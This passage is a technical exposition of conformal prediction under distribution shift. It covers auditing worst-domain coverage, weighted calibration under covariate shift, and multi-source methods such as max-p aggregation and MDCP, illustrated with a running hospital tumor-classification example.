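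A simulation can show how low the minimum coverage is likely to fall by chance. For each domain, the developer draws a random number of covered examples, assuming 90% coverage and the actual number of test examples, then records the lowest coverage over all domains. The developer repeats this thousands of times. With 50 domains of 100 examples each, the minimum falls below 79% in fewer than 2% of repetitions, so a measured minimum of 70% would be strong evidence that true coverage in that domain is below 90%.

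This comparison assumes that every domain's true coverage is exactly 90%. If the developer computed a separate threshold for each domain from 100 calibration examples, true coverage would vary by about 3 points between domains. The simulation should include this variation, which would lower the expected minimum from 83% to roughly 80%.

#### Confidence intervals

Confidence intervals also need a correction for the number of domains. If 50 domains each have 100 test examples and true coverage of 90%, the lowest observed coverage is expected to be about 83%. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard interval for proportions, then runs from about 75% to 89% for that domain and wrongly excludes 90%. A Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate of 5% by the 50 intervals, which widens the interval to about 68% to 92%, so it includes 90%.

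*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) reports ordinary 95% Wilson intervals for accuracy, sensitivity and specificity in each subgroup, and applies the Bonferroni correction to tests that compare each subgroup with all remaining examples. An analysis of coverage would also need to test each subgroup against the target coverage, because a subgroup can match the others while all of them fall short.

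Bounds that hold for many groups at once can be too cautious when some groups are tiny. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) explains that a single correction large enough for the noisiest group makes the bounds impractically wide for all groups. Its method gives less weight to deviations in small groups when calculating the correction.

A simpler check is to choose the worst domain on one half of the test data and measure its coverage on the other half. The selection effect does not bias the second measurement, so it will average 90% if all 50 domains are on target.

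#### Lower-tail averages and other summaries

The average of the lowest few domains is less sensitive to one unlucky result than the minimum. *Stylized Meta-Album* averages the three worst groups as one of its criteria for choosing a model. This average is still biased downward. Among 50 domains with the same true coverage and 100 examples each, the lowest five will average about 85%, so this average needs the same comparison with chance.

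*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) applies the idea to patients instead of listed groups. The user chooses a minimum subpopulation size and the characteristics that may define a subpopulation, such as age and race. The method estimates the worst average performance over all subpopulations of at least that size, including those defined by combinations of characteristics. It can also estimate how small a subpopulation can get before performance becomes unacceptable.

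Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, look for uneven coverage by training a second classifier to predict from the input whether the prediction set contains the true label. If coverage is 90% at every input, no such classifier can have a lower expected squared error than the constant prediction 0.9. If the second classifier has a lower error than that constant on data it wasn't trained on, this is evidence of uneven coverage.

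In the example with A and B, the constant prediction 0.9 has a mean squared error of 0.09. A classifier that recognizes the hospital and predicts 1 for A and 0.5 for B has an error of 0.05. The difference, 0.04, is the average squared distance between each hospital's recall and 90%. With a weak second classifier, the difference would be smaller or zero, so a zero difference does not prove that coverage is even.

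#### Held-out domains and set size

To estimate coverage at unseen hospitals, the developer must withhold whole hospitals from training, calibration and the choice of method. If the developer tried ten methods on the withheld hospitals and reported the best one, those hospitals would become development data.

If 5 randomly drawn hospitals all reach the target, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of hospitals that miss it is still 45%, even if coverage at each one is measured perfectly. If 20 hospitals all reach it, the bound is 14%. A developer with few hospitals can hold out each one in turn and train on the rest, but the resulting models share most of their training data, so the results are not independent.

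An evaluation should report set size alongside coverage for every domain and, where recall matters, for every label. Two hospitals may both have 90% coverage even though the prediction sets average 1.2 of 3 possible diagnoses at one and 2.8 at the other.

### An audit of zero-shot image classifiers

Sharma and Dutta (2026), in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, measured how far average coverage can hide failures for individual classes. They tested vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text. "Zero-shot" means that such a model can sort images into categories described in words without training on labeled examples for that task. They compared three model families, CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP, first described in papers from 2021 to 2023.

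Sharma and Dutta calibrated each model on half of the 50,000 validation photographs in ImageNet, aiming for 90% coverage. For the main results, the score of a label was the total probability of all labels at least as likely as that label. They kept the threshold fixed and tested it on the other half and on several shifted datasets, including ImageNet-Sketch, which has about 50 sketches for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They averaged the results over 10 random splits.

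On the sketches, average coverage was about 86% for all three families, 4 points below the target, but min-recall, the coverage for the worst class, was zero. No prediction set for a sketch of that class contained the true label.

Chance cannot explain this result. Sharma and Dutta simulated 1,000 classes with a true coverage of 90% and found that the lowest class coverage fell below 70% in only 2.5% of simulations. On the sketches, 10–12% of classes, or about a hundred, had coverage below 70%, and the 5th percentile of class coverage was between 52% and 57%.

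Distribution shift was only part of the cause of low worst-class coverage. Even on ordinary ImageNet photographs, the worst class had only about 20% coverage. Without any shift, CLIP's coverage on Stanford Cars, a dataset of 196 car models, averaged 90% but was 18% for the worst class.

The failing classes were hard to identify in advance from the photographs alone, at least with simple measures. Class coverage on the sketches had a rank correlation of about 0.7 with the model's per-class accuracy on the same sketches, but its correlations with coverage, accuracy and confidence on the original photographs were all below 0.2.

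Sharma and Dutta also tested several remedies. For CLIP on the sketches, the results were:

| Method | Data from the sketch domain | Average coverage | Worst-class coverage | Set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold from photographs | None | 86.2% | 0% | 26.7 |
| One threshold per class from photographs | None | 87.3% | 0% | 45.3 |
| Conf-OT, which realigns the scores of both datasets | Unlabeled sketches | 89.8% | 0% | 27.9 |
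| One threshold per class from sketches | Labeled sketches | 91.1% | 75% | 39.2 |

Conf-OT nearly restored average coverage but did not help the worst class, so a developer who checked only the average would have thought the problem was solved. Thresholds computed from labeled sketches raised the worst class's coverage to 75%. Sharma and Dutta point out that this is still below the 90% target. However, chance alone could lower the worst of 1,000 classes to 70%, so the result does not prove that any class's true coverage remained below target.

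Raising the target for average coverage was an alternative, but it made the prediction sets very large. With a single threshold set for 99.9% coverage on the photographs, the average set grew to 453 of the 1,000 labels, and coverage for CLIP's worst class on the sketches still reached only 31%.

Larger models did not solve the problem either. Accuracy on the sketches rose substantially across three sizes of each model family, but the share of classes below 70% stayed at 10–13%. The audit did not include medical images, and all the models used the same general type of image encoder, so the percentages may not carry over to a tumor classifier.

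## Reweighting calibration data under covariate shift

Suppose a new hospital sends some unlabeled slides before it starts using the classifier. If these slides differ from the calibration slides only by covariate shift, the developer can correct the threshold without any new labels. To do so, the developer gives more weight to calibration slides that resemble the new hospital's and less to the others. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues introduced this method, weighted conformal prediction, in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019).

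### The weighted threshold

The weights come from the density ratio w(x), which is how much more likely an image x is at the new hospital (the target) than in the calibration data (the source). An image that is twice as common at the target has w(x) = 2. For a new slide with image x, the steps are:

1. Compute w(xᵢ) for each of the n calibration slides and w(x) for the new slide. Let W be the sum of all n+1 values.
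2. Give the true-label score of calibration slide i the weight w(xᵢ)/W.
3. Give a score of infinity the new slide's own weight, w(x)/W.
4. Sort the scores and add up their weights, starting from the smallest score. The threshold is the first score at which the total reaches 1−α.
5. Form the prediction set from this threshold as in ordinary calibration.

If w(x) is 1 for every image, each score has weight 1/(n+1), and the procedure is ordinary split conformal prediction. Multiplying every w by the same constant changes nothing, because the constant also multiplies W.

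Tibshirani and colleagues prove that coverage at the target is at least 1−α for any score and any n, under three assumptions. The calibration slides must be independent draws from the source, and the new slide an independent draw from the target. P(y|x) must be the same at both. The target must not contain images that have zero probability at the source, a condition known as overlap.

In the ordinary proof, each of the n+1 slides is equally likely to be the new one. The weighted proof replaces these equal probabilities:

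1. Let p(x, y) be the density of slides at the source. Since P(y|x) does not change, the density at the target is w(x)·p(x, y).
2. Suppose we see all n+1 slides in shuffled order, without knowing which one is new. If slide i is the new one, the joint density is the product of all the p(x, y) terms times w(xᵢ). The product is the same whichever slide is new, so slide i is the new one with probability w(xᵢ)/W.
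3. The new slide's score s* therefore equals slide i's score with probability w(xᵢ)/W. It is at or below the weighted 1−α quantile of all n+1 scores with probability at least 1−α.
4. The developer doesn't know s*, so the procedure replaces it with infinity. This can only raise the threshold, so coverage is still at least 1−α.

However, coverage can be well above 1−α because a single slide can have a large share of the total weight, whereas in ordinary calibration each score has a weight of only 1/(n+1). Tibshirani and colleagues see no way to get a useful upper bound on coverage without further conditions on the weights.

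### Hospitals A, B and C again

In the earlier example, hospital A supplied 80% of the calibration tumors, with scores uniform on [0, 1], and hospital B supplied 20%, with scores uniform on [0, 2]. The pooled threshold was 1.0. Now suppose that A and B each supply half of the target's tumors, and that each image shows which hospital it came from, for instance through the scanner's colors. Each image's P(y|x) is then the one for its own hospital, so it stays the same when the mix of hospitals changes, even if the two hospitals' pathologists use different criteria.

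Each of A's tumors has weight 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and each of B's has weight 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. For a threshold t between 1 and 2, weighted recall is 0.5 + 0.5(t/2). Raising t from 1.0 to 1.6 therefore increases recall over the target's tumors from 75% to 90%.

The price is a noisier threshold, because the result depends more heavily on B's few tumors. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size, which Tibshirani and colleagues use, is

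effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

With 800 tumors from A and 200 from B, the weights sum to 1,000 and their squares sum to 1,562.5. The effective sample size is therefore 1,000²/1,562.5, or 640 unweighted tumors. If the target were B alone, tumors from A would have weight 0 and tumors from B weight 5, and the effective sample size would be 200.

With few calibration tumors, the weight at infinity also matters. Suppose there are 16 from A and 4 from B, so their weights total 20. For a new slide from A, the weight at infinity is 0.625/20.625, or 3%. For a new slide from B, it is 2.5/22.5, or 11%. This exceeds α = 0.1, so the threshold is infinite and the set includes "tumor" whatever its score. Under ordinary calibration, 20 tumors would be enough for a finite threshold.

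Reweighting the scores from A and B cannot raise recall at hospital C above 50% with a finite threshold, because half of the tumors at C score higher than any at A or B. If those tumors came from images that also occur at A or B, and P(y|x) were the same, then A or B would have such scores too. So either P(y|x) differs at C, or these images have zero probability at A and B and no finite weights exist for them.

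### Average coverage, recall and label shift

The theorem guarantees only average coverage over the target, so coverage can be lower in some parts of it. In the example with half of the tumors from each hospital, recall is 100% for A's patients and 80% for B's. Average coverage can also hide low recall for a rare diagnosis, with or without weights.

To guarantee recall for each label, the developer applies the same weights w(x) within each label. By Bayes' rule, the source density of images with true label y is proportional to P(x)·P(y|x). Moving to the target multiplies P(x) by w(x) and leaves P(y|x) unchanged, so this density is multiplied by w(x) and a constant. The constant cancels, so the weights are correct for tumor slides and benign slides separately.

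The target's slides are unlabeled, so the developer can't pick out its tumors to compare them with the source's. The developer can still estimate w(x) from all images and apply it to the calibration tumors alone. The effective sample size for a label comes only from the slides with that label, so it can be too small for a rare diagnosis even when the total is large.

Under label shift, by contrast, per-label thresholds remain valid on the target without weights. A single threshold for all labels would need weights that depend on the label instead of the image. In the earlier example of a cancer center where half of the slides show cancer and a clinic where 5% do, the weights would be 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 for cancer slides and 0.95/0.5 = 1.9 for benign ones.

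Mistaking label shift for covariate shift can make prediction sets larger than necessary. A smaller share of the clinic's images than of the center's look like cancer, so comparing unlabeled images would produce unequal weights. If a slide's appearance indicates cancer with probability 0.99 at the center, its weight is w(x) = 0.1 × 0.99 + 1.9 × 0.01 = 0.118. If the probability is only 0.1, the weight is 1.72. Cancer slides that look benign would therefore count almost 15 times as much as the obvious ones. This would raise the threshold for cancer, and the sets would list cancer for more patients than necessary, although the original threshold was already correct.

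### Estimating the density ratio

A developer rarely knows w(x), but can estimate it with a classifier. The developer labels source images 0 and target images 1, then trains a model to predict the probability p̂(x) that an image comes from the target. By Bayes' rule, the odds p̂(x)/(1−p̂(x)) are proportional to w(x), and the constant again cancels. In the example with A and B, if there are equal numbers of source and target tumors, a perfect classifier would give a probability of 0.385 for A's images and 0.714 for B's. The odds are 0.625 and 2.5, which are the correct weights.

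Tibshirani and colleagues tested reweighting in 2019 on 1,503 measurements of noise from NASA airfoils, a regression task with five input variables. They created a covariate shift by resampling the test data with known weights. Over 5,000 random splits with a 90% target, average coverage was 82.2% without weights, 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with weights estimated by either logistic regression or random forests. Coverage varied more between splits with the true weights than without any shift, and the smaller effective sample size fully explained the difference.

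With estimated weights, the exact guarantee no longer holds. Pournaderi (2026), in *Sketched Calibration for Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift*, gives a bound on the loss, which for ordinary weighted calibration is

coverage ≥ 1 − α − ½·E|ŵ(x) − w(x)|.

Here E is the average over source images, and ŵ is the estimated density ratio, scaled to have a mean of 1 over those images. Any such ŵ is the correct ratio for some target, though perhaps not the real one, and the procedure has coverage of at least 1−α for that imagined target. The last term is the total variation distance between the imagined and real targets' images, so coverage on the two can't differ by more than this. The argument requires the developer to estimate the weights on data separate from the calibration slides and the new slide.

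Suppose the developer believes that A supplies 60% of the target's tumors, when the true share is 50%. The weights are then 0.75 and 2.0, and the bound allows a loss of 10 points, so the guaranteed recall is 80%. The threshold is 1.5 instead of 1.6, so the actual recall is 87.5%. The bound shows how estimation error affects the guarantee, but the developer can't calculate the size of that effect without knowing the true w(x).

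### What goes wrong in high dimensions

Slide images have thousands of pixels, and even a compressed representation may have dozens of features. Reweighting has two difficulties that grow with the number of features, and better estimation can solve only one of them.

Even if the developer knows w(x) exactly, the effective sample size can be very small. In large samples it is about n/(1+χ²), where χ² is the chi-square divergence between the two distributions of images and 1+χ² is the average of w(x)² over source images. In the example with A and B, 1+χ² is 1.5625. If independent features shift separately, their values of 1+χ² multiply. With ten features that each shift as much as in the example, the product is about 87, so 1,000 calibration slides would have an effective sample size of about 12, and with twenty such features it would be less than one.

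Pournaderi proves that, for a fixed score, every rule that chooses a threshold from source data has a typical error of at least the order of √((1+χ²)/n) on some problem. An error of this size is therefore not specific to weighted conformal prediction.

The weights are also hard to estimate. With many features, a classifier may separate source from target almost perfectly, and small errors in its probabilities then become large errors in the weights. Raising p̂(x) from 0.99 to 0.999, for example, raises the odds used as the weight from 99 to 999. In the airfoil test, which had only five features, random forests sometimes estimated a probability of exactly 1, which implies an infinite weight, so Tibshirani and colleagues had to restrict the probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99.

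Reweighting may correct unnecessarily for differences that don't affect the scores, such as scanner colors that the model ignores. If the calibration and test images have no colors in common, their distributions don't overlap and w(x) does not exist, although the original threshold may still work.

### Repairs that avoid or limit extreme weights

An early method for handling uncertain weights came from Park, Dobriban, Lee and Bastani, who in 2022 extended PAC (probably approximately correct) prediction sets to covariate shift. Their method keeps each calibration example with a probability proportional to its weight, so the remaining examples resemble a sample from the target. With A and B, it would keep all of B's 200 tumors and about 200 of A's 800. If the developer has only a range for each weight, the method guards against the worst case within those ranges, so wider ranges generally produce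 larger prediction sets.

#### Likelihood-ratio regularization

In *Likelihood-Ratio Regularized Quantile Regression*, Joshi, Kiyani and colleagues (2025) avoid estimating w(x) directly. They use the pinball loss to fit a threshold that varies with the input. For 90% coverage, the loss is 0.9 per unit when the threshold is below the true-label score and 0.1 per unit when it is above, so the best constant threshold is the 90th percentile of the scores. A penalty term adjusts the fit toward the target domain.

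The penalty depends on w(x) only through certain averages. For any function h, the average of w(x)·h(x) over source images equals the average of h(x) over target images. The developer can estimate the target average from unlabeled slides without computing w(x).

Joshi and colleagues prove that coverage on the target domain falls short of the desired level by at most a small error that the developer can control. They report that their method outperforms existing ones on a regression task with crime data and an image classification task from WILDS, a collection of datasets with real distribution shifts.

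#### Kernel mean matching

*KMM-CP* (Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun, 2026) uses kernel mean matching to compute the weights directly, without a source-versus-target classifier. This method finds weights that make the averages of many smooth functions of the input nearly the same over the weighted calibration data as over the target inputs. It also caps each weight, at 30 in the paper's experiments, so that no single example can dominate.

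Their bound on the coverage error has one term for the remaining mismatch between the two sets of inputs and another proportional to one over the square root of the effective sample size. The bound shows the trade-off in reweighting, since more extreme weights may reduce the mismatch but also reduce the effective sample size. But it is too loose to certify a classifier, because with an effective sample size of 640 and 95% confidence, the second term alone is about 25 percentage points.

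A selective version also leaves out target inputs that have few counterparts in the calibration data and gives prediction sets only for the rest. The developer sets the share of inputs to keep, and the method chooses those inputs and the weights together.

Laghuvarapu and colleagues tested both versions on five datasets for predicting properties of molecules. The test set was the 15% of molecules farthest from the center of each dataset, and the weights used 64 features from a neural network. They measured the average gap between actual and target coverage over targets from 50% to 90%. The table shows this gap in percentage points, averaged across all five datasets and separately for HIV (whether a molecule inhibits the virus) and BBB-Martins (whether it crosses the blood–brain barrier).

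| Method | Mean of five datasets | HIV | BBB-Martins |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 24.4 | 18.5 | 42.4 |
| Source-versus-target classifier | 17.8 | 29.7 | 39.6 |
| Density estimates on 8 features | 14.0 | 14.5 | 32.9 |
| Kernel mean matching | 11.3 | 8.7 | 31.9 |
| Selective version, on the half it kept | 6.3 | 1.3 | 21.3 |

On the HIV dataset, weights from the classifier made coverage worse than using no weights. Kernel mean matching did better, but the main result of *KMM-CP*, a reduction of over 50% in the coverage gap, comes from the selective version, which was scored only on the half of the test molecules it selected as easier to match. Over all test molecules, kernel mean matching reduced the gap by about 19% relative to the density estimates on 8 features. On BBB-Martins, even the selective version's coverage was off by more than 20 points.

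Leaving out half of the candidates may be acceptable when a laboratory is choosing which molecules to test. But a hospital that left out half of its patients would have to send their slides to a pathologist, and those slides may be the hardest to read.

#### Compressing the input

Pournaderi's sketched calibration computes the weights from the density ratio of a sketch T(x) instead of the full input x. A sketch keeps some features and discards the rest. For example, it might keep the shape of cell nuclei and drop color. Sketching cannot increase χ², and it leaves fewer features from which to estimate the ratio.

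Covariate shift in x need not be covariate shift in T(x). If a discarded feature affects the label, a change in that feature looks like a change in the relation between T(x) and the label. Pournaderi calls this change the leakage, measures it with the total variation distance, and proves that coverage is at least 1−α minus the leakage. If the method compresses the input only to compute the weights and leaves the classifier's scores unchanged, the same guarantee holds with the leakage measured on the scores.

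Suppose the sketch in the example with A and B discards everything that identifies the hospital. All weights are then equal, and the threshold stays at 1.0. At the source, 90% of tumor scores are below 1.0, but only 75% are at the target, so the leakage is 0.15. The bound is 75%, which equals the actual recall. The leakage is zero if the sketch keeps every feature that affects the label, or every feature that affects the density ratio.

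Pournaderi tested the method in a simulated regression task with 40 features and 500 calibration points. With the largest shift in the table below, 1+χ² was 518, so the calibration data had an effective sample size of about one. The sketch reduced the features to the single combination that best predicted the outcome in the training data. The results are from 200 runs with a 90% coverage target.

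| Weights | Average coverage | Runs with coverage below 85% | Infinite prediction sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1% | 100% | 0% |
| All 40 features | 93.1% | 6% | 37.8% |
| All 40 features, capped at 20 | 89.2% | 21% | 0% |
| One-dimensional sketch | 92.3% | 7% | 8.0% |

Weighting on all features achieved its coverage partly by returning infinite sets for more than a third of test points. Capping the weights removed the infinite sets, but coverage was below 85% in a fifth of the runs. The sketch largely avoided both problems, but the simulation favors the sketch because the outcome depends on the input only through one combination of features. In another simulation, a random sketch of eight features tripled the length of the prediction intervals because the predictor also used the compressed input, which had lost most of the information needed for prediction.

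Choosing a good sketch is hard because the leakage depends on how labels behave at the target, and the developer needed weights because there are no labels there. When w(x) is known, the developer can estimate the leakage from labeled source data, but Pournaderi's error bound for this estimate depends on the full χ² that the sketch was meant to avoid. A few target labels would help in choosing between sketches, though the developer could also use them to calibrate directly.

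#### Localization across several sources

Hore, Chatterjee and Choudhury (2026), in *Multi-source conformal prediction*, calibrate near each new input instead of reweighting toward a whole target distribution. Each source hospital has its own model and calibration data. For a new slide, the method works as follows:

1. Add random noise to the slide's features to get a nearby point.
2. For each hospital, measure how densely its training slides cluster around that point, and select the hospital with the highest density.
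3. Compute a weighted threshold from that hospital's calibration slides, giving more weight to slides closer to the point. The new slide again has its own weight at infinity.
4. Use that hospital's model and threshold to form the prediction set.

The random point makes an exact guarantee possible within one source. Coverage at every exact input is out of reach, but coverage given the random nearby point is not. In the example with A and B, a slide that resembles B's would get a threshold close to B's own 1.8, so B's patients would no longer have to rely on a surplus at A. (Methods for known domains can get a similar effect by weighting each hospital according to a prediction of where the slide came from.)

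The method doesn't estimate w(x) or need a sample from the target, but it requires P(y|x) to be the same at every source and at the target. Every image that can occur at the target must also have nonzero probability at one or more sources. The target could still consist mostly of images that are uncommon at every source, because it does not have to be a mixture of the sources.

Two terms lower the coverage bound. One grows with the size of the neighborhood, and the other accounts for new slides in sparsely covered regions. Smaller neighborhoods reduce the first loss but can produce larger prediction sets. The second loss is hard to avoid in practice. With five hospitals, 1,000 training slides from each, and neighborhoods of a fixed radius, a region counts as sparse unless at least one hospital has more than 27% of its slides there.

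In simulations with ten sources and five features, Hore and colleagues found coverage close to the 90% target even when the test inputs were not a mixture of the sources. Combining the prediction sets of all sources instead gave nearly 100% coverage but much longer intervals. They also classified satellite images from five world regions into 62 types of land use. Coverage averaged 88.6%, with a median set size of about 7 labels, and Asia and Europe were harder than the other regions. The test images came from the same five regions as the calibration data, so this result does not show how the method would perform in a new region.

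### Missing target images and changes in P(y|x)

The developer usually has no images from an unseen target hospital in advance. The weights for calibration slides depend on the target's whole image distribution, and a single new slide gives little information about it. The developer can collect unlabeled slides for some weeks before relying on the prediction sets, or use summary statistics. Tibshirani and colleagues describe a hospital that won't share a sensitive characteristic of its patients, such as sex, but reports how common it is. If patients of the same sex have the same distribution of other inputs in both hospitals, the weights depend only on the two frequencies. If 50% of the source's patients and 70% of the target's are women, the weights are 1.4 for women and 0.6 for men. Localization doesn't need even these summary statistics, but it depends just as much on a stable P(y|x).

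A change in P(y|x) is harder to notice. Suppose A and B had identical distributions of images, and B's tumors scored higher only because its pathologists label more of the doubtful images as tumors. A classifier trained to separate B's images from the pooled ones would do no better than chance, so every weight would be 1. The threshold would stay at 1.0, and recall at B would still be 50%.

Reweighting also can't restore the coverage lost in Zou and Liu's simulation with noisier labels, however many unlabeled inputs the developer collects. Only the label noise changes in that simulation, so every correct weight is 1.

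## Sets that keep their coverage in every known domain

Reweighting by image cannot correct for hospitals that label the same images differently. If those hospitals have supplied labeled slides, a developer can instead calibrate a separate threshold for each hospital. The simplest way to combine the thresholds is to take the union of the prediction sets they give, which includes a label if its score is at or below any hospital's threshold.

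If every hospital uses the same score, a label that passes any threshold also passes the largest one, so the union is the same as applying the largest threshold to every slide. In the running example, the thresholds for 90% recall of tumors are 0.9 at hospital A and 1.8 at hospital B. With a threshold of 1.8, recall is 100% at A and 90% at B, up from 50% at B with the pooled threshold of 1.0. At hospital C, which supplied no calibration data, recall rises from 25% to 45%. However, the sets at A get larger, because the higher threshold adds "tumor" for more of the patients there who do not have one.

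### Max-p aggregation

Yang and Jin call the general form of this rule max-p aggregation. It expresses each hospital's verdict on a label as a p-value, so the hospitals can use different models and scores on different scales. For a new slide x and a candidate label y, the p-value at hospital k is

pₖ(y) = (1 + number of hospital k's calibration scores at or above sₖ(x, y)) / (nₖ + 1),

where sₖ is the hospital's score, with higher still meaning worse, and nₖ is its number of calibration slides. A small p-value means that y fits the new slide worse than the true labels fit almost all of the hospital's calibration slides. Keeping the labels with a p-value above α gives exactly the same set as the hospital's threshold. To combine the hospitals, the developer takes the largest p-value for each label and keeps the label if that value is above α.

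In the first example, invasive carcinoma had a score of 0.85 on the new slide, and one of the laboratory's 19 calibration slides scored at least that high. The label's p-value is therefore 2/20 = 0.10, which is not above 0.1, so the laboratory's own set leaves it out. If a second laboratory also has 19 calibration slides and four of them score 0.85 or higher, its p-value is 5/20 = 0.25, so the combined set includes invasive carcinoma.

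The coverage proof is short:

1. Suppose the new slide comes from hospital k. By the rank argument, the p-value of its true label at hospital k is at most α with probability at most α.
2. The largest p-value is never below hospital k's. It can be at most α only if hospital k's is too, so the combined set omits the true label with probability at most α.
3. This holds for every k and therefore, as shown earlier, for every mixture of the hospitals.

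The proof assumes nothing about how the hospitals are related. Their scanners, patients and labeling criteria may all differ. The developer needs to know which hospital each calibration slide came from, but doesn't need to know where the new slide came from.

To guarantee recall instead of average coverage, the developer can compute each label's p-value from only the calibration slides with that label. The same proof then gives recall of at least 1−α for every label at every listed hospital. This requires more data. At α = 0.1, every hospital needs at least nine slides of each diagnosis, and if any hospital has fewer for a diagnosis, that label appears in every prediction set at every hospital.

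Sampling error also raises the largest threshold as the number of hospitals grows. If 50 hospitals were identical and each supplied 100 calibration slides, the largest of their 50 thresholds would give about 96% coverage instead of 90%.

### When the union is larger than necessary

Some excess coverage is unavoidable when one rule has to work for several hospitals. Yang and Jin give the example of two sources, one with more spread-out labels than the other. A set large enough for the first will generally be too large for the second. But the union can be larger than the set from the best single rule, because each hospital's score ranks the labels without regard to the other hospitals.

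Suppose that each slide from two more hospitals, D and E, has one of four possible diagnoses. For simplicity, assume that all slides look alike and that each hospital's model gives the correct probabilities for that hospital.

| Diagnosis | Probability at D | Probability at E | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0.85 | 0.85 | 1.70 |
| Atypical | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| In situ carcinoma | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
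| Invasive carcinoma | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

Hospital D's 90% set contains benign and in situ, and hospital E's contains benign and invasive, so their union has three labels. A set with only benign and atypical would have 91% coverage at both hospitals. Atypical is not the second most probable label at either hospital, but it ranks second when the two hospitals' probabilities are added.

In this case, the smaller set would be a bad choice for a pathologist because it never lists cancer. A developer concerned about missed diagnoses should still calibrate each label separately, whatever the score.

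### Learning a shared score

Yang and Jin developed Multi-Distribution Conformal Prediction (MDCP) to find a score that gives small sets after max-p aggregation. They start with an idealized problem in which the developer knows fₖ(y|x), the probability of label y for image x at source k. For each image, the best set is the smallest one that contains at least 1−α of the probability at every source.

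To solve this problem, they give each source a nonnegative weight λₖ(x), which can vary from image to image, and add up the weighted probabilities of each label:

h(x, y) = λ₁(x)f₁(y|x) + … + λ_K(x)f_K(y|x).

Including a label adds one to the size of the set, and h measures how much the label contributes to meeting the coverage requirements. The best set therefore includes every label with h above 1 and leaves out every label with h below 1. Labels with h exactly equal to 1 may enter at random. The correct weights are those that maximize

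(1−α)[λ₁(x) + … + λ_K(x)] − Σ max(h(x, y) − 1, 0),

where the sum runs over all labels.

A source with a positive weight has coverage of exactly 1−α at that image, and a source with coverage above 1−α has a weight of zero. The sources with positive weights are therefore the hardest to cover. At least one weight is always positive, so the best set always has coverage of exactly 1−α for at least one source.

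For D and E, the best weights are both about 8.33. This gives h = 14.2 for benign, 1 for atypical and 0.75 for each carcinoma. Benign is always in the set, and atypical is included five times out of six, which brings coverage to exactly 90% at both hospitals. The average set size is 1.83, which equals the value of the expression above.

In practice, the developer has to estimate the probabilities and the weights. For classification, MDCP works as follows:

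1. Split each source's labeled data into a training part and a calibration part.
2. Fit one classifier per source on the training data, and another on the training data of all sources together.
3. Fit the weights as flexible functions of the input, for example with splines, by maximizing an estimate of the expression above over the training data.
4. Use −h(x, y) as the score for every source, so that higher is again worse.
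5. Compute a p-value for each source from its own calibration data, and keep each label whose largest p-value is above α.

Because the sources share a score, the last step is again equivalent to applying the largest threshold. This step guarantees coverage at every source even if the classifiers and weights are poor, although the sets may then be large. If the estimates converge to the true values as the data grow, the sets approach the ideal size, apart from labels with h exactly equal to 1. Yang and Jin use the requirement at every image only to design the score, and do not claim coverage at every image.

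#### Simulations and satellite images

Yang and Jin tested MDCP in a simulation with three sources and six classes. The ten input features had the same distribution at every source, but their relation to the labels differed, so reweighting by the inputs would not have helped. Each source supplied 2,000 examples, half of them for testing. Over 100 runs with a 90% coverage target, thresholds calibrated on a single source gave coverage far below the target on the others. The plain union and MDCP both reached the target even at the source where their coverage was lowest. When labels depended linearly on the features, MDCP's sets were on average 34.39% smaller than the union's, and nearly as small as those of a version that used the true probabilities.

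The plain union computed each source's p-value using only that source's classifier, whereas MDCP combined all three classifiers in one score. The main comparison did not include a shared score with equal weights, so it is unclear how much of the reduction came from learning the weights and how much from combining the classifiers.

Yang and Jin tested MDCP on FMoW (Functional Map of the World), a collection of real satellite images. They used 2016 images in 62 classes and treated six geographic regions as sources, one of them a catch-all "other". Thresholds from regions with plenty of data, such as the Americas, gave coverage well below the 90% target elsewhere. The plain union exceeded the target. MDCP came close to 90% in the worst region, and its sets were smaller than the union's and even some of those from a single region. The test images came from the same six regions, so the experiment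 confirms the guarantee for known regions but does not test it on a new region.

The gap between sources can be large in regression too. When Yang and Jin predicted a wealth index from satellite images, thresholds calibrated on only urban or only rural areas gave coverage as low as about 60%. MDCP kept coverage close to the target in both urban and rural areas, with shorter intervals than the plain union.

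### Weighting by a domain classifier

The developer can avoid most of the excess coverage at A if the records show which hospital each new slide came from. A's slides then get a threshold of 0.9 and B's a threshold of 1.8, which gives 90% recall at both. If they don't, features of the slide such as its colors may give some indication of the hospital.

Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, train a domain classifier to estimate the probability λ̂ₖ that a new input came from each known domain k. (These are probabilities of domains, unlike the weights in MDCP.) Let mₖ(t) be the number of domain k's calibration scores at or below t. The threshold for the new input is the smallest t for which

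λ̂₁m₁(t)/(n₁+1) + … + λ̂_K m_K(t)/(n_K+1) ≥ 1−α.

If the classifier assigns all its probability to one domain, the threshold is that domain's ordinary threshold. A tumor slide with equal probabilities for A and B gets a threshold of 1.6, because the weighted coverage there is 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 80% = 90%.

A second version averages the classifier's probabilities over a batch of new inputs and computes one threshold for the whole batch. If half the batch comes from each hospital, the threshold is 1.6 for everyone, and recall is 100% at A and 80% at B. This version aims for 90% coverage over the current mixture of hospitals, not at each hospital.

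#### What the domain classifier must get right

Wang and colleagues state coverage guarantees under several conditions. The strongest condition for the first version is that the domain classifier gives the true probability of each domain for every input. A weaker one is multicalibration, which here means that in every test mixture, inputs with the same predicted probabilities come from the domains in those proportions on average. The batch version requires only multiaccuracy, which means that the average prediction in every test mixture matches the true domain proportions.

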